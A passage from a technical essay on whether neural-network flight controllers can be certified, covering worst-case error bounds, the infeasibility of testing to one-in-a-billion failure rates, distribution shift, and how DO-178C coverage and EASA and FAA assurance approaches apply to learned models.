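Both constants can be hard to obtain. Engineers can bound $L_n$ by multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. This bound is usually too high, because the layers rarely all stretch in the same direction. Five layers that each stretch by at most 4 give a bound of 1,024, but the true constant may be far smaller. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) proves that a network can approximate its target as closely as desired with nearly the same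 Lipschitz constant, though this is another existence theorem.

$L_f$ requires a known target, which engineers have when a network copies an existing controller. A controller trained by reinforcement learning usually has no intended function to compare it with, so its approximation error is undefined, and any guarantee has to be about the closed loop itself.

The number of points to check grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A grid with 100 points per axis has ten billion points in five dimensions, which would take under three hours to check at a million per second. But an aircraft's velocity, attitude and rotation rate, each in three dimensions, already make nine variables, and checking the same grid would take about 32,000 years. The bound also loosens as dimensions are added. If $L_f$ and $L_n$ refer to straight-line distance, $h/2$ in the formula becomes $\sqrt d\,h/2$,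 the distance from the centre of a $d$-dimensional grid cell to the nearest checked point.

Engineers can avoid the grid by using the network's structure. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions, and the regions depend on which nodes are active. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) computes the largest error exactly by solving an optimisation problem that includes yes-or-no variables. Its networks copy model predictive control, which repeatedly plans the next stretch of motion by solving an optimisation problem. When the intended function is a finite table, engineers can also repair the network until it matches every entry.

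A more recent theorem, from *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026), requires few samples. It applies to networks whose nodes use tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve. For two such networks of the same design with $P$ parameters each, the largest difference anywhere in the region is at most a constant times the largest difference at $2P+1$ points, and almost any choice of points will do. The parameters must stay within a bounded set that excludes degenerate cases, such as two nodes that duplicate each other. A tanh network with 402 parameters, as many as the smallest of the quadcopter networks, would need 805 points.

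Grohs and Trödler prove that the constant exists but warn that it can be large. A tanh version of the spike at 0.5 never falls quite to zero, so in theory one could detect it from a sample some distance away. But with edges about 0.0002 wide, the spike's height at a distance of 0.01 is less than $10^{-80}$, and ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits.

A bound on the worst-case error does not by itself prove that the aircraft is safe. But if the original controller is guaranteed to keep the aircraft safe despite any disturbance to its commands up to a certain size, and the network's error is always smaller, that guarantee also covers the network. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses the network's Lipschitz constant to certify an error bound and shows how the original controller's safety and stability guarantees carry over.

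An approximation may keep less of the original controller's guarantee than an engineer wants. In the one-variable system, an error of at most 0.05 everywhere ensures that the state ends up within 0.05 of zero, because further out the pull of $-x$ is stronger than the error. A Lyapunov function generalizes this argument. The error bound does not ensure that the state reaches zero. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) reports this limit for networks trained on 1,000 samples of an existing controller. A small enough error kept the state bounded. Proving convergence also required the error to change slowly from one state to the next, but the error's Lipschitz constant, which bounds that rate of change, was generally orders of magnitude too large.

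### Conventional control also fits curves

Engineers interpolate between wind-tunnel measurements and between the entries of a gain schedule. They also analyse stability with linearised models, which replace each curve with its tangent. If being an approximation disqualified learned models, it would disqualify these methods too.

Engineers have used networks for the same jobs. Jorgensen describes a NASA network that learned an aircraft's aerodynamics from wind-tunnel tests, and also suggests using networks to compress tables of gains. The NASA network took less than thirty seconds to train, and in one series of tests it needed about 40 per cent less data. Its root-mean-square error was well under 1 per cent, but this is a kind of average, so it does not limit the largest error.

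The comparison is also fair because neither standard gain scheduling nor the usual clearance method provides a complete guarantee. But engineers have much better reason to expect a conventional curve to behave normally between data points.

Suppose an aileron gain schedule offsets the growth of aileron force with airspeed $V$, and the right gain is $(100/V)^2$, with $V$ in metres per second. The table holds 1.000 at 100 metres per second and 0.694 at 120. At 110, a straight line between these entries gives 0.847, which is 2.5 per cent above the right value of 0.826. If the size of a curve's second derivative never exceeds $M$, a straight line across a gap of width $h$ is wrong by at most $Mh^2/8$, which is 0.03 here. The usual gain margin of 6 decibels allows the loop gain to be up to 100 per cent too high.

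This calculation is possible because the schedule has only one or two inputs and engineers know the interpolation rule. A straight line between two entries cannot spike. A wrong entry affects only the neighbouring part of the table, whereas changing one weight in a network can alter its output almost everywhere.

Physics also helps engineers spot errors, because they expect the gains to follow the square law and can see when an entry breaks the pattern. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) note that a network's parameters do not come from physics or requirements, unlike those of a yaw controller or a Kalman filter, which combines a model of motion with noisy measurements.

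Finally, the margin suits the error it has to cover. It would not protect against a narrow spike, because the control law's slope at the spike's edges is thousands of times too steep.

Linearised models also have known limits. For a small angle $\theta$ in radians, engineers replace $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$, and the error is at most $\theta^3/6$. The approximation is half a per cent too high at 10 degrees and 21 per cent too high at 60, so an engineer can decide in advance where to stop using it. But according to Jorgensen, linearised models prepared in advance are often inadequate for highly nonlinear or noisy systems.

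Sampling theory supports the distinction between networks and simpler curves. Berner and colleagues note that $m$ samples exactly determine a polynomial in one variable of degree less than $m$. Grohs and colleagues add that the number of samples needed grows at about the same rate as the number of parameters for polynomials and certain kernel methods, which add up copies of a fixed function, but not for ReLU networks.

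Most of these differences depend on the network's size and task. A small network that replaces a two-input gain schedule could be checked at a million grid points in about a second. It might then have a firmer guarantee between those points than many tables do. The comparison with conventional control offers little support for a deep network with nine inputs and no target function.

### Extrapolation and underspecification

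A grid bound holds only inside the region that the grid covers. Outside it, two networks that fit the data equally well can behave in completely different ways. Here are two, each with a single input and two ReLU nodes:

$$\hat u_1(x)=-2\max(0,x)+2\max(0,-x),$$

$$\hat u_2(x)=2-2\max(0,x+1)+2\max(0,x-1).$$

Between $-1$ and 1, $\hat u_1$ and $\hat u_2$ both equal $-2x$. If a developer trains and tests on that range, both have zero average error and zero worst-case error. Above 1, $\hat u_1$ continues as $-2x$, while $\hat u_2$ stays at $-2$.

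Suppose that $\hat u_1$ and $\hat u_2$ each control the unstable system $x'=x+u$, and a gust pushes the state to 3. Under $\hat u_1$ the rate of change is $-3$, and the state returns to zero. Under $\hat u_2$ it is $3-2=+1$, and the state keeps growing, because $\hat u_2$ cannot recover once $x$ passes 2. Machine-learning researchers call it underspecification when the data and the training objective do not determine which of several equally good fits the developer gets.

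Conventional controllers also have limited ranges. A table stops at its last entry, and an actuator that has reached its limit acts much like $\hat u_2$. But engineers know where a table stops and can restrict the flight envelope to match. The limits of a training set are harder to identify when there are many inputs. The data might include every airspeed up to 250 metres per second and every angle of attack up to 20 degrees, but no flight that combines high speed with a high angle. Each instrument reading on such a flight would be within the range of the training data, even though the combination would be new.

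Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, hold that any guarantee about performance on unseen data requires a check that the inputs in operation fit the distribution identified during development. Their report is a joint project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software.

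Another precaution is to limit how much the network has to extrapolate. Durand and colleagues trained a runway detector on every runway where they expected to deploy it, at 65 airports and their alternates, and called this "healthy overfitting". Neither precaution would catch the flaw at 0.5, because 0.5 lies in the middle of the data.

Networks with equally good scores can also behave differently inside the tested region. Of the 27 quadcopter networks that Izzo and colleagues trained, eight had an average error of 0.0059 or 0.0060 on the held-out examples. Across these eight, the feedback delay that would destabilise the quadcopter at hover ranged from 24 to 71 milliseconds. After a small disturbance, the slowest part of the motion took from 0.9 to 2.3 seconds to shrink to a tenth of its size. The eight networks differ in depth and width, so they are not simply one design trained several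 times. Still, a developer who compared them by average error would have had no reason to choose the one that tolerates almost three times as much delay as the least tolerant.

Stability near hover depends on how steeply the network's commands change there, but the average error measures only how accurate the commands are. A developer could train many networks and keep the one with the best margin, but Izzo and colleagues left open how to train a network to meet a required margin.

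## What testing can show about rare failures

A developer who cannot bound a network's error everywhere can still try to measure how often the network fails. The aircraft might be acceptably safe if failures were rare enough. According to premise 4 of the objection, no feasible amount of testing can show that they are, because regulators allow a catastrophic failure condition only about once in a billion flight hours.

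### Three billion hours

Suppose that a system fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability that it runs for $T$ hours without failing is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. A tester who sees no failures wants to conclude that $\lambda$ is below $10^{-9}$. For 95 per cent confidence, the test must be so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through it:

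$$e^{-10^{-9}T}=0.05,\qquad T=10^{9}\ln 20\approx 3\times10^{9}\text{ hours}.$$

A thousand aircraft flying round the clock would need about 340 years to log 3 billion hours without a failure. One failure raises the required total to about 4.7 billion hours. If the developer then fixes the fault, the corrected software is strictly a new program, and its count starts at zero.

The same calculation is much less discouraging for less critical functions:

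| Level | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 days |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 year |
| B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 years |
| A | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, used the same exponential model in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their target was a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than $10^{-9}$ per hour. Ten copies of such a system would run for an average of about 114,000 years before the first failure.

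One of the shortcuts they examined is to track how reliability improves as programmers remove bugs, and to extend the trend. In an experiment they cite, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first bug was fixed to 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

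Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails independently once in a million executions, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Several networks trained on the same data would probably share mistakes too, especially in conditions that the data barely cover.

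Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by a different route. If a tester begins by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then sees $T$ hours without a failure, the chance of another $T$ hours without one is only one half. A billion failure-free hours would therefore give only an even chance of a second billion.

### The limit applies to all software

The limit also applies to hand-written software. Littlewood finds in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

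Regulators therefore accept development assurance in place of a measured failure rate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, thinks standards are unlikely to add an explicit reliability objective, because software reliability can be measured in some cases but is impractical to measure in others. He adds that where measurement is possible, a developer who only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

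On its own, premise 4 would also rule out every fly-by-wire airliner, so the objector has to identify something that conventional code has and a learned model lacks.

Neural networks are probably harder to test than conventional code because there is less reason to believe that a passed test carries over to untested inputs. Suppose a conventional program sounds a warning below 500 feet with the landing gear up. A test at 400 feet also covers 401, because a reviewer can read the code and see that it makes the same comparison at both heights. A test of a network at 400 feet doesn't show what it will do at 401 unless someone also bounds how fast the output can change. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes the difficulty to non-deterministic outputs, but a frozen network's outputs are repeatable.

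Conventional software also has a long record. Citing a 2011 source, Levy and Perl (2026) write in *Bounding the Black Box* that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, so the crashes do not strictly contradict the claim, but the requirements were unsafe.

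Good process and a good record do not add up to a failure rate. They support a different belief, that a program probably has no catastrophic fault at all. Let $q$ be the probability that it has none. If it does have one, assume the worst possible failure rate. After $T$ hours without a failure,

$$P(\text{failure in the next hour})\;\le\;\frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{1}{eT},$$

where $e\approx2.718$. The worst rate is about $1/T$, since a much higher rate would probably have caused a failure already and a much lower one hardly matters in the next hour. If reviewers can justify $q=0.99$, about 3.7 million failure-free hours bring the bound down to $10^{-9}$. If they can justify only $q=0.5$, they need about 370 million.

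The 99 per cent is a judgement that nobody can check by testing the program, and the first aircraft to carry passengers would not yet have the required hours. This is still a better statement of the objection than the three-billion-hour figure alone. Reviewers who can follow a program's logic have some basis for a high $q$. For a network, a good test score would not give them that basis, and they would need something else, such as a proof covering the whole operating region.

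### Generalisation bounds

Machine-learning theory offers its own way to extend results from tested inputs to untested ones. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new inputs than on the examples already seen. Suppose a tester runs a finished network on $n$ independent inputs and counts an error whenever its command is off by more than some tolerance. Let $\hat R$ be the share of errors in the test and $R$ the share among all inputs drawn in the same way. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

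$$R\;\le\;\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 test inputs and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. This margin holds for a network of any size, provided that nobody used the test inputs to train or choose the network.

A bound based on the training examples is harder to get, because training selects a network that does well on exactly those examples. The classical remedy is a bound that holds for every network that training could have produced. If a network has $W$ parameters stored in 32 bits each, there are at most $2^{32W}$ possibilities, and the margin becomes

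$$\sqrt{\frac{32W\ln 2+\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

The smallest of the European Space Agency's quadcopter networks had 402 parameters and was trained on about 9.4 million examples. If those examples were independent, the margin would be 2.2 percentage points. For a network with a million parameters trained on the same data, it would be 109 points. Theorists call a bound this large vacuous, because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

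More refined bounds replace the count of possible networks with other measures of complexity. But a large network can fit a training set perfectly even when the labels are random, and it then does no better than chance on new examples. Any bound that uses only the network's size and training score must allow for that outcome.

EASA's *MLEAP* project, which published its final report in 2024, tried such bounds on networks for collision avoidance, for transcribing air traffic control speech and for finding damage in photographs of aircraft. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the work over two years. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks and inconclusive for deep ones. The team also warns that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network can score better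 on them and still do worse on new data.

Flight-control research often uses small networks, so vacuous bounds are less of a problem there than in vision. Precision is a greater problem, because a margin of 2.2 percentage points is 22 million times larger than $10^{-9}$ and applies per command, and a controller issues thousands of commands every hour. EASA's contractors set a target of 95 per cent accuracy for damage detection, and noted that a developer also has to know how the errors in the remaining 5 per cent are distributed.

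### When service differs from the tests

Every bound of this kind assumes that inputs in service come from the same probability distribution as those in the test. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) states this as a goal the applicant has to meet: acceptable performance on the certification data must imply acceptable performance in operation. The paper contrasts radar, where engineers can model each step of detection from known physics, with a camera network, which faces changes in light and weather that nobody can practically model. The network's developers therefore have to analyse it statistically.

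Suppose a controller fails once in every ten hours of severe icing and never in other conditions. If icing makes up one test hour in 100,000, the controller fails about once in a million test hours. For an operator who flies colder routes, with icing in one hour out of 1,000, the same controller will fail about once in 10,000 hours. The test result was correct for the conditions tested.

Engineers can allow for a limited shift in conditions between testing and service. If no condition is more than 100 times as common in service as in the tests, the failure rate in service is at most 100 times the test rate. But no such factor exists for a condition that the tests left out, and engineers can't easily check for omissions. None of the methods that EASA's contractors tried directly measured whether a data set was complete and representative, and all of them needed expert interpretation.

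Correcting the inputs can also hide a difference instead of removing it. Cima and colleagues give the example of a very dark image that software brightens to a normal level. The brightened image passes a brightness check, but it may contain less information than one taken in good light.

A developer can test a network by having it compute commands while the existing autopilot flies the aircraft. Thousands of such flights would show how often the two disagree in states the autopilot reaches. They would give little evidence about the states the network would reach if it were in control, because a controller influences which states occur.

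### From errors per command to failures per hour

Developers usually measure errors per input, but safety is measured per flight hour. A controller that issues 50 commands a second makes 180,000 decisions an hour. If each has error probability $p$, the expected number of errors per hour is $180{,}000\,p$. An error rate of one in a billion decisions means 0.00018 errors an hour, or about one every 5,600 hours. Keeping the rate below $10^{-9}$ errors per hour would require $p$ to be below about $5.6\times10^{-15}$. Butler and Finelli calculated a similar figure, $2.8\times10^{-15}$, for their ten-hour flight with ten inputs a second.

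Multiplying by 180,000 gives the right average number of wrong commands, but not the rate at which the aircraft is lost, which depends on how the errors are grouped in time.

Suppose that one command in a thousand is wrong, and that the aircraft is lost after 25 wrong commands in a row, which take half a second. If errors are independent, the chance that any particular 25 commands are all wrong is $0.001^{25}=10^{-75}$, so the aircraft will effectively never be lost this way. If errors instead come in runs of 50, the controller still makes 180 wrong commands an hour on average, but they form 3.6 runs, each long enough to lose the aircraft. A test on separate, randomly chosen inputs would give the same score in both cases.

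Either pattern can occur in a real network. An isolated flaw may affect one camera frame and not the next, because a tiny change in the image is enough to avoid it. But Cima and colleagues explain that if the training data included few examples from some region of the operating range, errors are likely to persist for as long as the aircraft stays there. Persistent errors also make the usual remedy, smoothing the network's outputs with a conventional filter, less effective, because such filters typically assume that successive errors are uncorrelated. Cima and colleagues recommend checking average errors separately in different parts of the operating range. This can reveal a weak region if someone has defined that region as one of the parts to check.

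### A proposal for statistical certificates

Levy and Perl want to make statistical testing the basis of certification. A regulator would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer would then estimate the failure probability by sampling, without looking inside the network. Their example is a camera network for emergency braking in cars, for which they use aviation's figure of $10^{-9}$ per hour.

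The developer takes images that the network classifies correctly and randomly distorts each one many times to imitate glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise. For every distorted copy, the software records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer. For each original image, it fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to these scores and uses the curve's tail to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. It averages the estimates over all the images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The network passes if the total is no more than the regulator's limit.

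Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for it. The numbers also look impractical. For a margin of $10^{-9}$ at 99 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires

$$n=\frac{\ln 100}{2\times(10^{-9})^2}\approx2.3\times10^{18}$$

images, which would take about 73,000 years at a million a second. Simple pass-or-fail trials with no failures would need only 4.6 billion. Even then, the result would be a probability per image, which Levy and Perl compare with a limit per hour without allowing for the number of images in an hour. Their sample also leaves out the images that the network gets wrong before any distortion.

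The use of the bell curve is more worrying, because a probability of $10^{-9}$ lies six standard deviations from the mean, where a sample of a thousand copies will almost certainly contain nothing. If one distortion in a million triggers a narrow flaw, the thousand copies will miss it 99.9 per cent of the time and may still fit the curve well. The true failure probability would be at least a thousand times the $10^{-9}$ limit. Levy and Perl acknowledge that missing such a flaw could lead to an unsafe system being certified.

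They cite a comparison with exact calculations on 300-neuron collision-avoidance networks, in which the sampling method was accurate to within 1 per cent and took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculations took hours. The comparison is useful evidence that the method works for failure probabilities of a few per cent, but it cannot show that the method works for probabilities of one in a billion.

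### Simulation and the search for rare failures

An earlier framework set an easier target. In 2023, Durand and colleagues described how the company Xwing might certify its runway detector, a network that finds the corners of a runway in a camera image. Other software checks the network's output, and the network does not move the controls. They assigned the detector level C and allowed at most one failure in 10,000 approaches.

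Their final test set had 3,488 real images from nine flights. Images from the same flight are not independent, but even if they had been, and the network had made no mistakes, the test would have shown with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was below about one in 1,160 images. Demonstrating the limit directly would take 30,000 approaches without a failure. Xwing's cargo airline was operating more than 400 flights a week, so it could have reached that number in about a year and a half.

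Durand and colleagues used simulation instead, with a search method called Bayesian safety validation. The software tests the detector at a few points, fits a statistical model that predicts where the detector will fail, and uses the model to choose the next points. It then weights the predicted failures by how often each condition occurs. In their demonstration, the conditions were distance from the runway and angle of approach. They deliberately stopped after 33 steps, when the estimated failure rate was 5.8 per 1,000 approaches, or 58 times the limit. Based on the map of failures, one remedy would be to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway.

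The weighting step, called importance sampling, can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a controller fails only in severe storms, which affect one flight in 10,000. An engineer simulates 1,000 storm flights and sees 20 failures. The overall failure rate is then 2 per cent of one in 10,000, or two per million flights. Without the weighting, the engineer would need to simulate about ten million flights to see as many failures.

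But the engineer has to know which conditions to search. A search over distance and approach angle will not find a failure caused by low sun, and a statistical model that assumes failures form broad regions can miss a narrow one. The search is more useful for finding faults than for proving that none remain.

Brute-force testing has also become more practical. Butler and Finelli recognised that tests faster than real time could in theory demonstrate very low failure rates, but they saw little prospect of this for flight control, where a test took at least as long as the operation it simulated. A modern developer can simulate many aircraft in parallel. Three billion flight hours at 50 commands a second come to $5.4\times10^{14}$ commands. A cluster that simulated 100 million commands a second would finish in about two months, which seems feasible for a small network and a simple aircraft model.

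The weak point is then the simulator, whose developers have to get both the aircraft's behaviour and the frequency of each condition right. In the storm example, if storms are ten times as common as the engineer assumed, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. Durand and colleagues recommend checking the simulator by flying some of the test points that the search selects. These flights can expose errors in conditions that someone has thought to test, but real data are scarcest for the rare events that matter most at $10^{-9}$. If the simulator leaves out a form of icing that makes the controller fail once in ten million hours, the controller could pass all three billion simulated hours and still fail in service a hundred times as often as the limit allows.

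## Requirements, traceability and what regulators accept

Regulators accept conventional flight software based on development assurance under DO-178C. Premise 5 of the objection is that DO-178C's methods do not transfer to learned parameters, and a single small requirement is enough to show which methods fail.

### From requirement to code

Suppose a system requirement limits an autopilot to 30 degrees of bank. The software team restates it as a high-level requirement that the software shall never command more than 30 degrees in either direction. A designer then writes low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from without further information. One of them might be "if the computed command is above 30, output 30". The programmer writes an if-statement that does this. A tester supplies a computed command of 45 and checks that the output is 30.

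A reviewer can use the team's traceability record to confirm that the code implements every requirement, or to find out why any given line is there.

Now suppose the team trains a network to compute the bank command from the heading error, airspeed and roll rate. The system requirement and the high-level requirement stay the same, but the designer cannot write the low-level ones. Weight number 217 might be −0.0381, and no reviewer can tell which requirement it serves or whether −0.0400 would have been wrong. A programmer still writes the code that multiplies and adds, and can trace that code to a description of the network. The FAA calls this part of the work "entirely traditional". Traceability is lost between the description of the network and the requirement the network is supposed to meet.

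The bank limit is easy to enforce with a conventional if-statement, placed after the network, that caps bank commands at 30 degrees. Such a check does not work for a requirement about how the aircraft moves over time, such as settling on a new heading without oscillating.

### What structural coverage is for

DO-178C requires more structural coverage at higher assurance levels. It requires none at level D. At level C the tests must execute every statement, and at level B they must also produce every outcome of each decision. Level A adds condition-by-condition tests like the three for the landing-gear warning.

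The main use of code coverage is to find functions that nobody asked for, though people often treat it as a score for thorough testing. Testers write their tests from the requirements, not from the code. If those tests leave some code unexecuted, a requirement is missing, a test is missing, or the code should not be there. Suppose a programmer added a branch during flight trials that doubles a gain when a test switch is on, and then forgot about it. No requirement mentions the switch, so no test turns it on, and the coverage report lists the branch as never executed.

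The flawed control law from the discussion of average error should output $-2x$, but near $x=0.5$ its output is too high by as much as 1. In hand-written code, the flaw would be a branch that adds 1 when $x$ lies between 0.4995 and 0.5005. Tests at 0.3 and 0.8 would never enter the branch, so the coverage report would show that it had not been run.

In a ReLU network, three nodes are enough to produce a similar flaw, this time with sloping sides:

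$$b(x)=2000\,\big[\max(0,x-0.4995)-2\max(0,x-0.5)+\max(0,x-0.5005)\big].$$

At $x=0.5$ this adds 1 to the command. At $x=0.8$ the three terms are 601, −1,200 and 599, which sum to zero. A test at 0.8 therefore executes every line of the code, including the lines responsible for the flaw, and activates all three nodes, but the output is still correct because the terms cancel.

Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every neuron takes part in every computation, so a single test case can reach 100 per cent coverage. The code for a simple network is mostly one loop that multiplies, adds and compares the result with zero. An input that makes some nodes positive and others negative produces both outcomes of that comparison, so even the level A criterion is almost trivial to meet.

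Researchers have proposed counting nodes instead of lines of code. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel list such measures among the possible remedies for level C and above, but say they need further analysis. A simple measure would require each node to be on in at least one test and off in at least one other. In the example, all three nodes are off at 0.3 and on at 0.8, so tests at those two values would satisfy this measure and miss the flaw.

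A stricter measure would require a test in every region where the network is linear. Those tests would find this flaw, which occupies two such regions. But a single layer of 50 nodes with nine inputs can have up to 3.2 billion regions, and further layers can add many more.

Conventional avionics also contains numbers that coverage does not check. A gain schedule is a table with some short interpolation code, and a few tests can cover the code without revealing a wrong entry in the table. DO-178C treats such tables as parameter data items, which developers verify separately from the code. A reviewer can compare a gain with the analysis that produced it, but could not check a network's weights this way even if a developer classed them as parameter data, because a weight has no independently correct value. Losing coverage would be tolerable if engineers had another way to look for unintended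 behaviour in a network, as they do with tables.

### The trained model and the code on board

Engineers train and test a network on one computer, but the aircraft runs it as different code on a different processor. Every test result from the first computer is therefore evidence about a slightly different function from the one the aircraft runs.

The two can differ for ordinary reasons. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot hold the extra 1. If the computer does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. Signed eight-bit integers stop at 127, so a programmer has to decide what 127 + 1 should produce. Software libraries also use different polynomials to approximate functions such as tanh.

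Engineers could demand a copy that matches the original in every bit, but they would have to reverse-engineer the training software, which changes regularly. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a weaker condition: the copy must still meet every error limit that the original met. Let $\hat f_1$ be the trained model, $\hat f_2$ the copy on board and $\varepsilon$ the largest difference between them on the test inputs. For the mean absolute error,

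$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat f_2(x_i)-f(x_i)|\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat f_1(x_i)-f(x_i)|+\varepsilon .$$

One of their networks estimates a helicopter's weight. Its mean absolute error was 0.053 and the designer's limit was 0.07, so the code on an embedded processor could differ from the trained model by up to 0.017. They repeated the calculation for seven other measures, and the strictest allowed a difference of 0.008. On 4,288 test samples, the code never differed from the model by more than 0.0000007, which is less than a ten-thousandth of that strictest allowance.

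Versions that used less precise 12-bit or 10-bit integers failed, as did one that used bfloat16, which keeps fewer significant digits than the standard 16-bit format. Fourteen-bit integers passed for the weight estimator but failed for a second network, which estimates the loads on the aircraft, so engineers have to check the number format for each network separately.

The tools are another source of error. The open-source code generators that Valot and colleagues tried could not handle the weight estimator's recurrent layers, which carry information from one time step to the next, so the team rebuilt the network by hand in a design tool. They also found that ONNX, a widely used format for exchanging networks, does not define what happens when a result is too large for its number format.

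The figure of 0.0000007 is the maximum over sampled inputs, and Valot and colleagues leave a proof for all inputs to later work. Such a proof should be much easier than one about the network's original errors, because engineers know exactly how computers round. When a computer adds $n$ products in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error is at most about $n\times6\times10^{-8}$ times the sum of the products' sizes. For 50 products, that is three parts in a million. An engineer can carry this bound through the layers to obtain a limit for every input in a stated range, provided no intermediate result overflows. Ordinary numerical analysis can therefore supply this proof, at least for small networks.

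### Requirements on the whole function

The lack of traceability between weights and requirements is harder to fix. One response is to treat the network as a single unit with its own requirements instead of tracing individual weights. An engineer might require that the bank command stay within half a degree of a reference control law for every heading error and every speed from 60 to 120 metres per second. Because the requirement covers all these inputs, the engineer must verify the network's output for all of them.

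The FAA and NASA are exploring a framework of this kind, called the Overarching Properties. An applicant argues for intent (the stated behaviour is what people want), correctness (the system does what its developers stated) and innocuity (nothing else in the system causes unacceptable harm). They can support each argument with whatever evidence suits the technology.

A proof that covers every input is stronger than structural coverage in one respect. The flaw at $x=0.5$ would violate a half-degree limit, so proving that limit throughout the region would rule out any such flaw there.

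But the proof covers only the properties that were specified. Suppose the requirements limit the size of each aileron command but not how quickly the commands may alternate. A network could meet all of them and still move the ailerons back and forth fast enough to cause damage. A reviewer of hand-written code might have noticed an unexplained branch, but a network has no such branches. The requirements for a learned model therefore have to be more complete than those for ordinary software.

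Writing requirements is less of a problem for inner-loop control than for camera recognition, because control engineers already write them for stability, margins, overshoot and control activity.

### Learning assurance

EASA has concentrated on how developers build the model. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) concedes that learned behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by breaking requirements into smaller ones. Its alternative is learning assurance, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe as extending development assurance to data and training. Under this approach, developers do planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and copes with new inputs.

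The work follows a W-shaped process. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through larger and larger tests. The W joins two Vs. In the first, developers write requirements for the learned part, collect and check data, train the model and test it. In the second, they turn the model into software or hardware for the aircraft and verify the result. The semantics-preservation work belongs where the two Vs meet.

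Under EASA's objectives, developers must choose performance measures, test on independent data and check that the data are complete and correctly labelled. They must also be able to trace each version of the model to its raw data and its training run. If a network misreads signs in the rain, an investigator can then check whether only a few training images showed rain.

This kind of traceability explains where a weight came from but not what it does. It helps engineers prevent and diagnose errors, but unlike coverage analysis in ordinary software, it does not help them show that no dangerous error remains. EASA also asks for numerical limits on how much worse the model can do on new inputs. As calculated earlier, such a limit is around two percentage points even for a small quadcopter network with millions of training examples, which is too loose to support a level A claim.

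### The FAA's measured characteristics

The FAA has a different emphasis. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it is concerned that the draft industry standard concentrates on the development process instead of on evaluating the finished model. In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and supply evidence:

- precision, or how closely the outputs match the expected ones
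- behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain
- expected error in use, as a statistical estimate
- level of confidence in the output
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data over all valid inputs

This preference is surprising because the regulator accepts ordinary software largely on the basis of the process used to develop it. The likely explanation is that reviewers of ordinary software can also read the code. They cannot read a network in the same way, so the case for accepting it has to rely more on measurements of the finished model.

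The list contains most of what an engineer needs to calculate the grid bound on worst-case error. Precision at the checked points gives the largest error found there, completeness gives the spacing between the points, and sensitivity gives the rate at which the output can change. But the sensitivity has to be a proven maximum. In the flawed network, the output changes by 2 per unit of input almost everywhere and by about 2,000 inside the flaw, so an engineer who measured sensitivity at a few hundred points would probably record 2. Whether the FAA's approach could support critical functions depends on whether the FAA accepts sampled values of these characteristics or requires proven ones.

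### The runway-sign network

Dmitriev and colleagues tried to apply DO-178C, as it is now written, to a neural network. In their hypothetical system, the network finds airport signs in camera images while an aircraft taxis, and conventional software then reads the text. They considered three uses for the same network. The system is level D if it only reads signs aloud to the pilot, level C if it brakes the aircraft when the crew ignores a no-entry sign, and level B or A if it guides a pilotless aircraft on the ground.

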